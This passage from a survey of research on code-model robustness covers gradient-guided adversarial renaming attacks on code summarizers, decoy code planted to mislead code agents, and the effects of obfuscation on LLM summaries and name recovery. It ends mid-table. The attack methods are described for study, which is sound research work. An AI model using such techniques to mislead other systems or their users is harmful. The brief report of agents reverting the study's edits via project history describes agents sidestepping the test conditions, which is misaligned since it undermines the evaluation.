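A weak attacker fills the hole with a random word. A strong attacker has white-box access and calculates which word would do the most harm. The calculation starts with a placeholder in the hole. The model represents this placeholder as a long row of zeros with a single one, whose position identifies the token. If $v$ is that row, the attacker takes one step in the direction that makes the model's error grow fastest, and then picks the word with the largest entry:

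$$v' = v + \eta \cdot \nabla_v L(w, z[s], y), \qquad r = \arg\max v'$$

Here $z[s]$ is the program with the placeholder $s$ in its hole, $y$ is the correct name, $w$ is the model's parameters, $L$ is the error, $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is the chosen word. No real name lies halfway between two others, but the model's arithmetic still works on a mixture of words, so this attacker can use calculus to find a promising whole word, though the result is approximate.

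### Several edits in a row

An attacker who may apply $k$ edits in a row is called a $k$-adversary. If $Q^k$ is the set of all sequences of $k$ edits, with every possible filling of their holes, the $k$-adversary looks for the sequence $q$ that makes the error largest:

$$\max_{q \in Q^k} L(w, q(x), y)$$

With $k = 1$, the attacker tries all eight edits on a method, fills each hole and keeps the edit that does the most damage to that method. With $k = 5$ there are $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences even before anyone fills a hole, which is too many to try on 20,000 test methods. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore drew ten sequences at random and kept the worst. These are the F1 scores on one of their Java datasets:

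| Attack | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| One edit, random word | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| One edit, chosen word | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| Five edits, random words | 18.8 | 24.4 |
| Five edits, chosen words | 11.5 | 15.5 |

An attack that made five edits with chosen words lowered seq2seq's score by 70% and code2seq's by 63%. It also cut both models' scores by more than half on the other three datasets, two of which are in Python. The attack tried ten sequences of edits, and trying more would have made it somewhat stronger. On a seq2seq model trained to resist attacks, going from ten sequences to fifty increased the drop in score from 8.1 points to 10.4.

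Using the syntax tree gave code2seq a better score on unedited code but little protection against edits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that one edit to a program can alter many of the paths through the tree that code2seq reads.

### New structure or new words?

To separate the effects of structure and words, it helps to look at each edit alone. The next table gives the loss in F1 points when the attacker has only that edit, first with a random word in the hole and then with a chosen one:

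| Edit | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, chosen | code2seq, random | code2seq, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try-catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Replace `true` or `false` | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
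| Unroll `while` loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The try-catch row is the most informative because both attackers add the same structure and differ only in the name they give the caught error. Seq2seq loses 2.5 points with a random name and 9.4 with a chosen one, so choosing the name accounts for almost three quarters of the loss. For code2seq the share is slightly higher, at 6.4 of 7.8 points.

The remaining 2.5 points don't isolate the effect of structure either, because the edit also adds words such as `try` and `catch`, and even a random name is a new word. Loop unrolling adds no new name and has almost no effect.

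An attacker can wrap any method in try-catch, but many methods contain no `while` loop to unroll. Because the table averages over all the test methods, it makes unrolling look weaker than it is on methods that do contain such a loop. The table therefore can't show that structure hardly matters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also found that unrolling made other edits more damaging when the attacker combined them.

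### One or two statements can decide the name

Wang and Wang (2023), in *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, looked for the parts of a method that these models used. They tested code2seq and an older related model, code2vec, by deleting statements from a method for as long as the predicted name stayed the same. They use the term "seed" for the smallest set of statements that still produces the same name.

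Most seeds had at most two statements, and on average they contained about a fifth of the method's tokens. This alone isn't necessarily a fault, because a person can also recognise some methods from a single line. For example, `return n * f(n-1)` is nearly enough to identify a factorial function, which multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to `n`.

The seeds were often the wrong lines. For example, two Java methods named `saveBitmapToFile` both call `compress`, which writes the image out, but the seeds that Wang and Wang show for code2seq omit that call. They consist of lines that close a file, record an error or display a message such as "save to file failed". The parameter types also mattered, since changing `Bitmap` to `Image` in the method's header changed the prediction. When Wang and Wang put versions of these lines into unrelated code, code2seq still predicted `saveBitmapToFile`.

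They used the seeds to build adversarial examples, by making small edits only in the statements that the model relied on. They used four kinds of edit:

- renaming a variable;
- swapping operands, as in `duration + childHits` for `childHits + duration`;
- replacing a call with an equivalent one, such as `Items.contains(target)` for `Items.indexOf(target) != -1`;
- changing the order of two statements.

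These edits could change the prediction for every test method that the models had named correctly, with changes of at most two steps in the syntax tree. The paper's example of reordering moves the log message "Item added." to before the line that adds the item. If adding the item fails, the new version has already logged a success, so even this small edit can change the program's behaviour.

The factorial function provides the best evidence that structure can matter even when the words stay the same. code2vec named it correctly when the last line was `return n * f(n-1)`. When that line was reordered to `return f(n-1) * n`, none of the model's five most likely names was close, and its first choice had a higher probability than the correct name had before.

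### The same question for full comments

Method names are very short, so it isn't obvious that these results apply to whole sentences. Li, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, tested small Transformers that write full comments. They applied more than twenty kinds of edit in each of two languages, without searching for the most harmful ones, and sorted them into five families. The table shows the change in BLEU for the version of the model that reads code as plain text:

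| Family of edits | Example | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | `for` loop to `while` loop | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Statements | `x += 1` to `x = x + 1` | −0.4% | −0.4% |
| Single tokens, except names | `int` to `long` | −0.6% | −1.4% |
| Insertions and deletions | add unrelated code | −5.3% | −5.2% |
| Names | variables to `var1`, `var2` | −8.0% | −4.8% |

The three families that restructure existing code have almost no effect on the average score. Scores fall when edits insert or delete text or change names, which agrees with the results for method names. Adding unrelated code did more harm than the average for its family. In Python, it lowered the BLEU score by 16% when the code was added at the front of the function and by 10% when it was added at the end.

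Individual comments can change even when the average score doesn't. One Java method in the study builds a list of database table names, and the model described it as "create the table names for the given table". When Li and colleagues turned its `for` loop into a `while` loop, the comment became "create a table descriptor for the given table", which is wrong. Renaming all the variables produced "create the types of the types". The average can stay the same if changing the loop makes some comments worse and brings others closer to the reference. The scores were also low before the edits, between 11 and 14 out of 100, so the comments had little overlap with the references to lose.

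Li and colleagues also gave the model a version of the code with its syntax tree. In Python, this reduced the drop in score after renaming from 4.8% to 1.2%. But that model scored lower than the plain-text model on unedited code, and still did after renaming, at 12.78 against 13.17. In Java, the syntax tree made little difference to the drop.

### Code agents in rewritten repositories

These three studies tested small networks that read one function at a time and gave a single answer. Much programming work now goes to code agents, which are large language models connected to tools that let them search a repository (all of a project's files), open and edit files, and run programs and tests.

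*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether code agents can still fix bugs and make requested changes after someone rewrites the repository without changing its behaviour. An agent succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. The study doesn't involve writing comments.

The 54 tasks come from two collections of real software issues, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The four models were Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model ran in two scaffolds, programs that connect a model to its tools. Mini-SWE agent provides only a command line, while OpenCode provides helper agents and separate tools for jobs such as searching and editing.

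For each rewritten repository, a program picked three of 14 kinds of edit at random. It always applied them to the files that the agent would need to change and, with varying probability, to other files. Most of the edits are structural, such as swapping the branches of an `if` statement, unrolling loops and adding dead code. Two insert words from the issue's description into dead code to mislead agents that search for those words. Only one edit changes existing names, and only those of some local variables.

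Preserving behaviour takes more care across a repository than in a single function. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is safe for numbers but not for text, where the order matters, so the editing program makes this change only if it can determine the types. Mahmud and colleagues applied each kind of edit wherever possible in three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test result changed.

Agents' behaviour varies between runs, so one failure after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it. Each agent therefore attempted each task 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 rewritten versions. With 54 tasks and eight combinations of model and scaffold, there were 17,280 runs.

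The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and task collection. Most of the falls were small, and six were statistically significant. These are the averages over the four models:

| Scaffold | Tasks | Success on original code | Average fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 81.2% | 1.7 |
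| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 |

The largest fall was 6.7 points, for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. With OpenCode on the same collection, Opus lost less than any other model. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with one scaffold and 5.2 with the other. A model's result in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of its result in another.

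Success rates also understate the effect, because successful runs often cost more. On SWE-bench Verified, their cost rose for every combination of model and scaffold, by up to 23%.

### Why an agent may cope better

Falls of a few points can't be compared directly with the 70% that seq2seq lost, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues searched for harmful edits, while Mahmud and colleagues drew theirs at random and targeted only about 7% of the source lines in a typical repository. The newer models are also much more capable. No experiment here tests the same model on the same edited function with and without tools, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the tools.

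The tools probably help. A model that reads one function has only its text, so a misleading word may be the strongest clue available. An agent can also run the function to see what it returns, and look up where the rest of the project calls it and what the tests check. In this study, the tests were unaltered and each task came with an English description of the problem.

Some agents removed the edits. MiniMax, working with mini-SWE agent, looked through the history of one project, found that the latest change had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version. Mahmud and colleagues had to limit the number of decoys because agents did this so often. Someone who receives deliberately confusing code from a stranger will rarely have a clean copy to restore.

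Tools can also mislead an agent. In one project, Opus searched for a word from the issue, and decoys containing the same word misled it. In another, a test failed and Kimi blamed a harmless edit that had split a piece of text in two. Kimi then submitted its own faulty change without fixing it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested names and structure separately. Agents using mini-SWE agent worked on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one version of each repository, the agent saw new names for the project's own files, classes and functions, so that `QuerySet`, for example, became `LedgerSuite`. A second version put functions in a different order, and a third rewrote code near the bug in another way. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

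| Model | Original | New names | New order | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 |

Renaming again did more damage than structural edits for every model. But the comparison favours that result, because the renaming covered the whole repository and the structural edits only the files or passages that needed fixing.

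Prior exposure to the code may also have affected the results. The projects in SWE-bench Verified are famous, and Chen and colleagues found signs that more than 65% of the tasks were already familiar to the models. New names may have hurt partly by making familiar code hard to recognise. When Chen and colleagues applied all their changes together to 110 newer tasks, GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% (about 19 tasks) with or without the changes, but that is too few to rule out a modest effect.

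With all the changes in place, the agents recovered mostly by finding and examining more code. More than 80% of their additional actions went on this rather than on editing or testing. In one task from the web framework Django, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the altered one, and reached the same fix both times.

Chen and colleagues also had agents answer questions about three repositories, a task closer to writing a summary. Renaming lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 66.4 out of 100. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.5, but it took 41% more actions. Reordering and rewriting code lowered either model's score by about one point at most.

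An agent can skip that extra exploration when writing a comment. If it fixes a bug incorrectly, it may see a test fail and try again, but no test fails when a comment is wrong. An agent asked to describe a function could read it once and answer, with no more information than the older models had.

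## Erasing names from code given to large language models

ACCENT and most of the attacks that followed it replace one meaningful name with another. A cruder edit replaces every name with something meaningless, such as `var_1`, which leaves a model with little more than the structure of the code. Code like this is common outside experiments. Companies often obfuscate a program before they release it, rewriting it to be harder to read without changing its behaviour. People who write malicious software do the same to slow down anyone who studies it.

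Mondal, Lodha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Code Summarization*, altered function and variable names in three programming languages to test whether Transformer models understood code or relied on its wording. Later studies have examined the same question in general large language models.

### A Minesweeper game without its names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave a Python class (a bundle of data and the functions that work on it) to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The class implements Minesweeper, a computer game in which the player uncovers the squares of a grid and tries to avoid hidden mines. The code contained names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`. GPT-4o named the game and described how it is set up, played and won.

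Le and colleagues then replaced the names and asked again. GPT-4o described the code line by line, including updates to a grid and additions to neighbouring cells, but didn't mention a game.

The second summary describes what the program does, without the purpose that the first gave. Even if it is accurate, it is of little use to someone who wants to know what the program is for. GPT-4o arguably had enough evidence to do better. A grid whose cells count the marked cells around them is the most distinctive feature of Minesweeper, and a programmer who knows the game might well recognise it whatever names the code used.

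### Four models and two kinds of program

To see whether this was typical, Le and colleagues tested four models on two collections of Python code. ClassEval consists of classes like the Minesweeper one, which resemble ordinary application code. LiveCodeBench consists of solutions to problems from programming contests. For ClassEval, the models summarised each class as a whole and each of its methods. GPT-4o compared the summaries with reference summaries and marked them, and Le and colleagues converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100:

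| Code summarised | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes, original | 87.3 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| Classes, renamed | 58.7 | 72.1 | 76.7 | 66.4 |
| Methods, original | 65.9 | 55.9 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| Methods, renamed | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| Contest code, original | 73.4 | 87.7 | 83.6 | 77.5 |
| Contest code, renamed | 70.1 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 78.2 |

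On average, scores fell by 18.6 points for classes, 10.0 for methods and 3.4 for contest code. In the paper's running text, the fall for contest code is below three points, and Llama 4 Maverick's score on renamed contest code is 80.2 instead of 78.2. These differences are consistent with each other, since a score of 80.2 would reduce the average fall to 2.9. On methods, three of the four models lost less than 8 points and GPT-4o lost 21.3, which raised the average, although the text describes a loss of about 9 to 12 points "across models".

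The four models scored within 1.5 points of one another on classes with the original names, but DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o were 18 points apart after the renaming. ACCENT also widened the gaps between the older comment generators.

GPT-4o scored both its own summaries and those of the other models, and it gave its own method summaries about ten points more than any other model's. This may be a sign of bias. But the scores for GPT-4o's summaries fell the most after renaming, so this bias can't explain the drop.

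A bigger difficulty is that Le and colleagues pooled the summary scores from four kinds of renaming. Two kinds erase meaning by replacing names with placeholders such as `var1` or strings of characters that look alike. The other two introduce wrong meanings by using medical terms or names that suggest a different behaviour. Some of the fall in scores may therefore be due to false names rather than missing ones.

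### Purpose in the structure and purpose in the names

One of the contest solutions is a function called `makeSmallestPalindrome`. Here it is with meaningless names:

```python
def f(a):
    a = list(a)
    b = len(a)
    for c in range(b):
        d = min(a[c], a[b - 1 - c])
        a[c] = d
        a[b - 1 - c] = d
    return "".join(a)
```

Given the text "race", the function returns "eaae". It writes the same letter into the first and last positions, then into the second and second-to-last, and so on. There is hardly any reason to do this except to make a palindrome, a text that reads the same in both directions. Le and colleagues report that the summary was the same with and without the original variable names, and that it correctly mentioned a palindrome. (The summary left out that the function always keeps the letter that comes earlier in the alphabet. The call to `min` shows this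 in both versions, so missing names were not to blame.)

Erasing names also removes less information from contest code. The median variable name is about two characters long in LiveCodeBench and about eight in ClassEval. Contest programmers write for speed, and their problems call for well-known algorithms that appear many times in a model's training data.

Application code is different, because its purpose often lies outside the program. Consider this function:

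```python
def f(a, b):
    if b >= 10:
        return a * 0.9
    return a
```

The code might give a discount on orders of at least ten items, or cut the pension of people who retire ten years early. A reader could have told which from the original names, but can't tell from the structure alone.

A class is also longer than a contest solution, and its methods do several different things, so a one-paragraph summary of a class has to generalise more. The difference in names is a good explanation for the difference in scores, but Le and colleagues did not test it separately from the difference in size.

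### Can anyone recover a purpose that has gone?

Perhaps the second Minesweeper summary was right. Similarly, a summary of the velocity function could correctly omit velocity once the names had been removed. If a summary of the function with the factor of 0.9 mentioned discounts, that would be a guess, and a person relying on the summary could not tell that it was one.

The scoring doesn't account for this. Le and colleagues write that the judge rated five qualities, including faithfulness, but under the instructions they print, it gives a single mark from 1 to 5 and sees only the reference summary and the new one, not the code. False names in the code therefore can't mislead it. But if the reference describes a game and the new summary accurately describes changes to a grid, the judge can't verify the new summary. The instructions assign a 2 to a summary that misses most of the key functionality.

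GPT-4o's average of 58.7 on renamed classes corresponds to a mark of about 3, which the instructions define as partially correct. That average could come from true summaries that don't state the code's purpose, from false summaries, or from a mix of both. Le and colleagues don't report how many summaries were false.

### Predicting what a program returns

The objection doesn't apply to a second task in the same study. Le and colleagues gave each model a program and an input, and asked it to predict the result. The functions `smallest` and `pick`, shown earlier, both return 3 for the list 7, 3, 5, and a reader can work that out without the names. Renaming removes nothing the task requires, so a model that relied only on the code's logic would score the same before and after.

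They used only programs with many possible paths through the code, which left 37 samples from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each sample five times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two kinds of renaming that erase meaning:

| Model | ClassEval, original | Placeholders | Lookalikes | Contest code, original | Placeholders | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
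| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 |
| Average | 85.1 | 81.4 | 75.8 | 90.4 | 83.5 | 76.3 |

Placeholders are a fairer test than lookalike names. Lookalike names are both meaningless and hard to tell apart, so a model can lose points by confusing one variable with another. With placeholders, the average score fell by 3.7 points on ClassEval and 7.0 on contest code.

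The ClassEval result is weak evidence. Each of the 37 samples is worth 2.7 points, so the average model lost only one to two samples. Llama 4 Maverick improved slightly. The contest result is stronger evidence, but the drops varied. Le and colleagues report double-digit drops for nearly all models on contest code, which is roughly true for lookalike names. With placeholder names, only Llama 4 Maverick had a drop that large, and DeepSeek V3 lost less than one point.

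Erasing names hurt results on contest code more, which is odd because its variable names are so uninformative. Le and colleagues suspected that the models were partly relying on memorized answers. Contest problems and their solutions are widely available online, and a familiar name could help a model recall a result from its training.

They tested this by making up new inputs whose correct outputs differed from those in the original dataset. They dropped programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true and false, because a match could be luck. A model that works through the code should give the new output, while one that relies on memory may give the old one. On contest code with its original names, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 samples and Llama 4 Maverick for 9. With lookalike names, each did so for 5. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output, which is consistent with its small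 loss from placeholders.

A descriptive name can also give a model a shortcut even when it has not memorised the answer. In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a Java program uses a method named `binomialCoefficient` to compute the number of ways to choose two things out of three. The model recognised the name and applied the textbook formula instead of following the code. The answer was right, but it would have been the same if the code had contained a bug.

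These results partly answer the objection. The models had everything they needed to predict the outputs and still did worse, so missing information doesn't explain all of the loss caused by renaming. Some of it came from weaker recall, which means the models' scores on the original code were too high.

But the results don't show that the class summaries were wrong. The models lost 4 to 7 points on a task where no necessary information was missing, and almost 19 on one where the code's purpose was often missing. The two scales measure different things, so the numbers can't be subtracted from each other, but much of the larger loss probably reflects purposes that nobody could have recovered from the code.

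### ClassEval-Obf

Le and colleagues released ClassEval-Obf, a version of ClassEval with all four kinds of renaming, to test how well models predict outputs. Without the original names, a model has fewer ways to recall an answer, so its score should depend more on following the code. Most models' scores fell by 3% to 7% compared with the original ClassEval.

The paper's abstract also credits ClassEval-Obf with reducing "inflated performance gaps". If this refers to gaps between models, the results don't support it. The best model was 16.0 points ahead of the worst on the original ClassEval programs, 16.2 points ahead with placeholders and 18.0 with lookalikes. Renaming also leaves a program's structure unchanged, so a model may still be able to recognise a familiar program.

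### Three edits and five models

A study from January 2026 measured the effect of losing the function's name separately from that of losing the rest. Zeng, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Readability-Robust Code Summarization via Meta Curriculum Learning*, took 2,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet and asked five models for a one-line description of each. They then repeated the request with three edited versions:

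- dead code, such as calculations whose results nothing uses and branches that can never run;
- a meaningless function name;
- meaningless identifiers such as `var_1` and `var_2`, except for names from outside libraries.

These are the SBERT similarities between the models' descriptions and the programmers' own comments, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Original | Dead code | No function name | Renamed identifiers |
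|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 62.74 | 57.44 | 57.97 | 51.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86 | 59.95 | 58.96 | 53.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.24 | 59.35 | 60.58 | 55.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.08 | 57.28 | 58.83 | 53.24 |
| GPT-4o | 62.06 | 57.85 | 57.31 | 52.09 |
| Average | 62.80 | 58.37 | 58.73 | 52.96 |

Each edit lowered the score of every model, and the five models lost similar amounts. Renaming identifiers lowered scores about twice as much as either of the other edits.

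Renaming lowered GPT-4o's BLEU score from 14.71 to 12.79, a relative loss of 13%, which is close to the 16% loss in SBERT similarity. BLEU fell by less than two points and SBERT by ten, but the BLEU score was low to start with. Both relative losses are much smaller than the worst under ACCENT, but ACCENT searched for the most harmful names, while Zeng and colleagues used the same uninformative placeholders for every function.

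Du and colleagues had found that attacks on generated comments worked best when they changed the method name and parameters. Here, erasing the function name alone lowered scores by 4.1 points on average. When Zeng and colleagues later built training datasets, they renamed identifiers in code whose function name they had already erased. If they did the same in this test, variables and parameters account for the other 5.8 of the 9.8 points lost under renaming. The models therefore used names throughout the function, not just the function's own name.

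The objection to the class summaries also applies to these scores, since programmers' comments often reuse words from the names. It doesn't apply to adding dead code, which leaves all the original names in place. That edit still lowered similarity by 4.4 points, slightly more than deleting the function's name did.

One reason is that dead code adds new words. In an example from the same paper, a function called `filter_new` adds a filter to a list. Zeng and colleagues inserted lines that did arithmetic with variables called `finances`, `acanthoses` and `glassless`, and a small model summarised the result as "Filter a new glass".

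Zeng and colleagues also looked at code that is hard to read for ordinary reasons, using a small collection of functions that people had rated for readability. They split the collection at the median rating. The five models' average similarity was 56.8 for the more readable half and 45.4 for the less readable half. This difference is larger than any the edits produced, but the two halves contain different functions. The less readable ones may also do more complicated things or have worse reference comments, so the comparison can't show that poor readability caused the difference.

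### Better prompts and a reasoning model

A user who gets a poor summary might try asking in a different way. Zeng and colleagues tried three alternatives to the plain request on DeepSeek-V3. They gave the model three worked examples, led it through a list of questions before it wrote the comment, or told it to find problems in its first answer and improve it. The scores are SBERT similarities again:

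| Prompt | Original | Dead code | No function name | Renamed identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 62.86 | 59.95 | 58.96 | 53.05 |
| Three examples | 60.82 | 59.39 | 57.32 | 53.42 |
| Step-by-step questions | 59.48 | 54.16 | 55.52 | 49.48 |
| Self-criticism | 56.67 | 49.70 | 53.62 | 46.42 |

Only one of the twelve scores for the alternatives is higher than the plain request's score, and only by 0.4 points. Worked examples show a model what kind of comment the user wants, but they contain no information about the function it has to comment on.

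The step-by-step prompt was a poor fit for this test. Its first question is "What is the name of the function?" After the renaming, the correct answer is a meaningless name such as `func_1`. The other questions cover the inputs, the return value, special requirements and dependencies. None of them asks the model to follow the code through an example or to work out what problem it solves. The low scores are evidence against this list of questions, but only weak evidence about step-by-step reasoning in general.

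Self-criticism gave the worst results, even on unedited code. Sun and colleagues found the same with GPT-3.5. A model that has to find faults in a good answer may replace it with a worse one. The scores may overstate the harm, because answers that become longer and more detailed also become less like a programmer's short comment.

A fairer test of reasoning is a model trained for it. QwQ-32B writes out its working before it answers. Zeng and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family that answers directly:

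| Model | Original | Dead code | No function name | Renamed identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 61.68 | 54.84 | 56.78 | 49.65 |
| QwQ-32B | 60.78 | 57.80 | 56.70 | 51.42 |

QwQ lost 3.0 points to dead code, compared with 6.8 for the other model, and 9.4 points to renaming, compared with 12.0. Its BLEU scores fit Zeng and colleagues' description of it as steadier but slightly worse overall, though its average SBERT similarity over the four columns is about a point higher than the other model's.

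One would expect this pattern if QwQ works through the code. Anyone who follows a function step by step will notice that a variable is never used again and can leave it out of the summary, but they can't recover a purpose that only the names conveyed. Zeng and colleagues conclude that neither prompts nor reasoning solves the problem, and turn to their own training method, RoFTCodeSum.

### A test that includes GPT-5

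The models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025. Tang, Sarikayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agent4cs*, included OpenAI's later GPT-5 in a test on code files from six public repositories. They renamed the identifiers and removed the documentation. In their system, one agent writes a summary and a second suggests improvements. These are the SBERT similarities, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Original | Renamed | Fall |
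|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 53.0 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.2 | 67.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 61.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.7 | 62.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.7 | 61.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.8 | 56.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.6 | 57.8 | 2.8 |

GPT-4o's fall is close to the 10.0 points found by Zeng and colleagues, though the code and method differed. The other six models lost far less. Progress in models may not explain this, since Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, lost only 1.4 points. Summarising whole files probably helped, because a file contains more evidence than a single function. Five of the six repositories also come from datasets that are several years old, so the models may have been trained on the code.

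GPT-4.1's near-perfect result also depends on the set-up. The model lost 3.3 points with one of the two simpler methods that Tang and colleagues used for comparison. GPT-5 lost between 2.5 and 5.9 points, depending on the method.

Tang and colleagues also had four language models rate each summary from 1 to 4 against the code instead of a reference. For GPT-5's summaries, none of the four average ratings changed by more than 0.08 after the renaming. This is limited support for the idea that a summary can lose its resemblance to the programmer's comment and still describe the code correctly, because the ratings were almost at the maximum before the renaming and had little room to show differences. Three software developers also rated summaries, but only those of the original code.

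GPT-5 has successors, and none of these three studies of summaries tested the leading models of late 2026. The evidence suggests that removing names now lowers some models' scores by only a few points, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to better models.

### Recovering the lost names

If a model could work out the original names, or good substitutes, the damage would be reversible. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tested this on 51 recent Java projects. They ran three common obfuscation programs, which replaced the names of classes, methods and fields with short, meaningless ones such as `a` or `b`. Then they told each model which names in a method were fake and asked it for better ones.

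The tests used three models whose parameters are publicly available. Qwen3-30B-A3B dates from April 2025, and OLMo 3.1-32B was trained on data up to December 2024. The 31 July 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash is much newer, and its developer reports that it scores close to Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

The models received different amounts of surrounding code, all of it with the names removed as well. The table gives the percentage of names that they recovered exactly, averaged over about 176,000 methods:

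| Code supplied | Qwen3 | OLMo 3.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method alone | 5.67 | 4.63 | 9.86 |
| Plus an outline of its class | 7.49 | 6.32 | 13.50 |
| Plus the whole class | 8.35 | 6.47 | 15.77 |
| Plus methods that call it or that it calls | 8.42 | 6.46 | 16.42 |
| The method and passages found by a search of the project | 5.79 | 5.48 | 14.31 |
| The method and one or two look-ups chosen by the model | 5.90 | 5.31 | 12.09 |

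Even the best result leaves more than four fifths of the names unrecovered, but exact matching is a harsh standard. In one example, Qwen3 suggested `logger` where the programmer had written `log`. That counts as a failure, though it would serve a reader just as well. Won, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REBENCH*, cite an earlier finding that two developers choose the same name for the same function only 6.9% of the time. By that standard, DeepSeek's 14.0% for method names, with the most surrounding code, is respectable. (Java's conventions help here, since many method names simply combine `get` with the name of a field.)

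Wider context raised DeepSeek's exact matches by two thirds. Some of the information about purpose missing from the method was therefore still present elsewhere in the project, even though every name there had been erased too. OLMo gained almost nothing from context beyond the class outline.

Class names were the hardest to recover in this setting. When given the most surrounding code, DeepSeek recovered 24.9% of field names exactly, 14.0% of method names and 8.2% of class names. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that a class name often stands for an abstract idea defined elsewhere in the program, while the use of a field is usually visible in the method. This agrees with the results on summaries, where descriptions of whole classes worsened most.

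The models did use the code's structure when it had no meaningful names. In a smaller test with 100 methods, an obfuscation program also rewrote the order in which the code runs. The suggested names' similarity in meaning to the originals fell from 47.3 to 44.7 out of 100 for Qwen3 and from 45.2 to 43.4 for OLMo.

DeepSeek's model may lead partly because it memorised some of the code during training. The projects all appeared between August 2025 and June 2026, after Qwen3's release and OLMo's training cutoff but before DeepSeek's model was released. OLMo's training data is public, so Queyrut and colleagues could search it and remove the few hundred methods they found there. They could not do this for Qwen3 or DeepSeek's model.

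Real use is also harder than this test. Someone with an obfuscated program has to find out which names are fake before replacing them, and when Qwen3 and OLMo worked from their own lists of names they suspected were fake, they got about half as many exact matches. But the last row of the table probably understates what an agent can do. The model had to choose its one or two look-ups before it saw any result, and it received at most 700 tokens of code. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested on bug fixing could explore freely.

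Compiled programs are even harder, because compiling can rearrange the code as well as discard the names. Won and colleagues tested seven models of 13 to 15 billion parameters on such programs. The F1 scores for variables in optimised code for ordinary 64-bit processors were around 0.05 out of 1, even with credit for synonyms. *REFORGE* (2026) covers seven contemporary models on a similar task, but presents its accuracy figures only to illustrate a testing method.

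A suggested name can also be plausible but wrong, and someone who has only the obfuscated program can't check it against the original name. The risk is greater if the code already contains a wrong name. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study on Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept such names when it reconstructed obfuscated code.

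## Giving large language models false names and false comments

A false name gives a model wrong information about the code, whereas a placeholder such as `var_1` gives it none. If someone renames `repulsion` to `attraction`, a reader who trusts the name will think the code pulls objects together when it pushes them apart. Le and colleagues pooled both kinds of renaming in their summary scores, so those scores can't show which does more harm.

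Shen and colleagues tested them separately on 600 functions from CodeSearchNet. They made three renamed versions of each function: one with names of similar meaning, one with placeholders, and one with names taken from an unrelated function. Then they asked four models for one-sentence summaries. The scores are ROUGE-L, which resembles BLEU but looks for the longest series of words that the summary and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come in between:

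| Model | Original | Similar names | Placeholders | False names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
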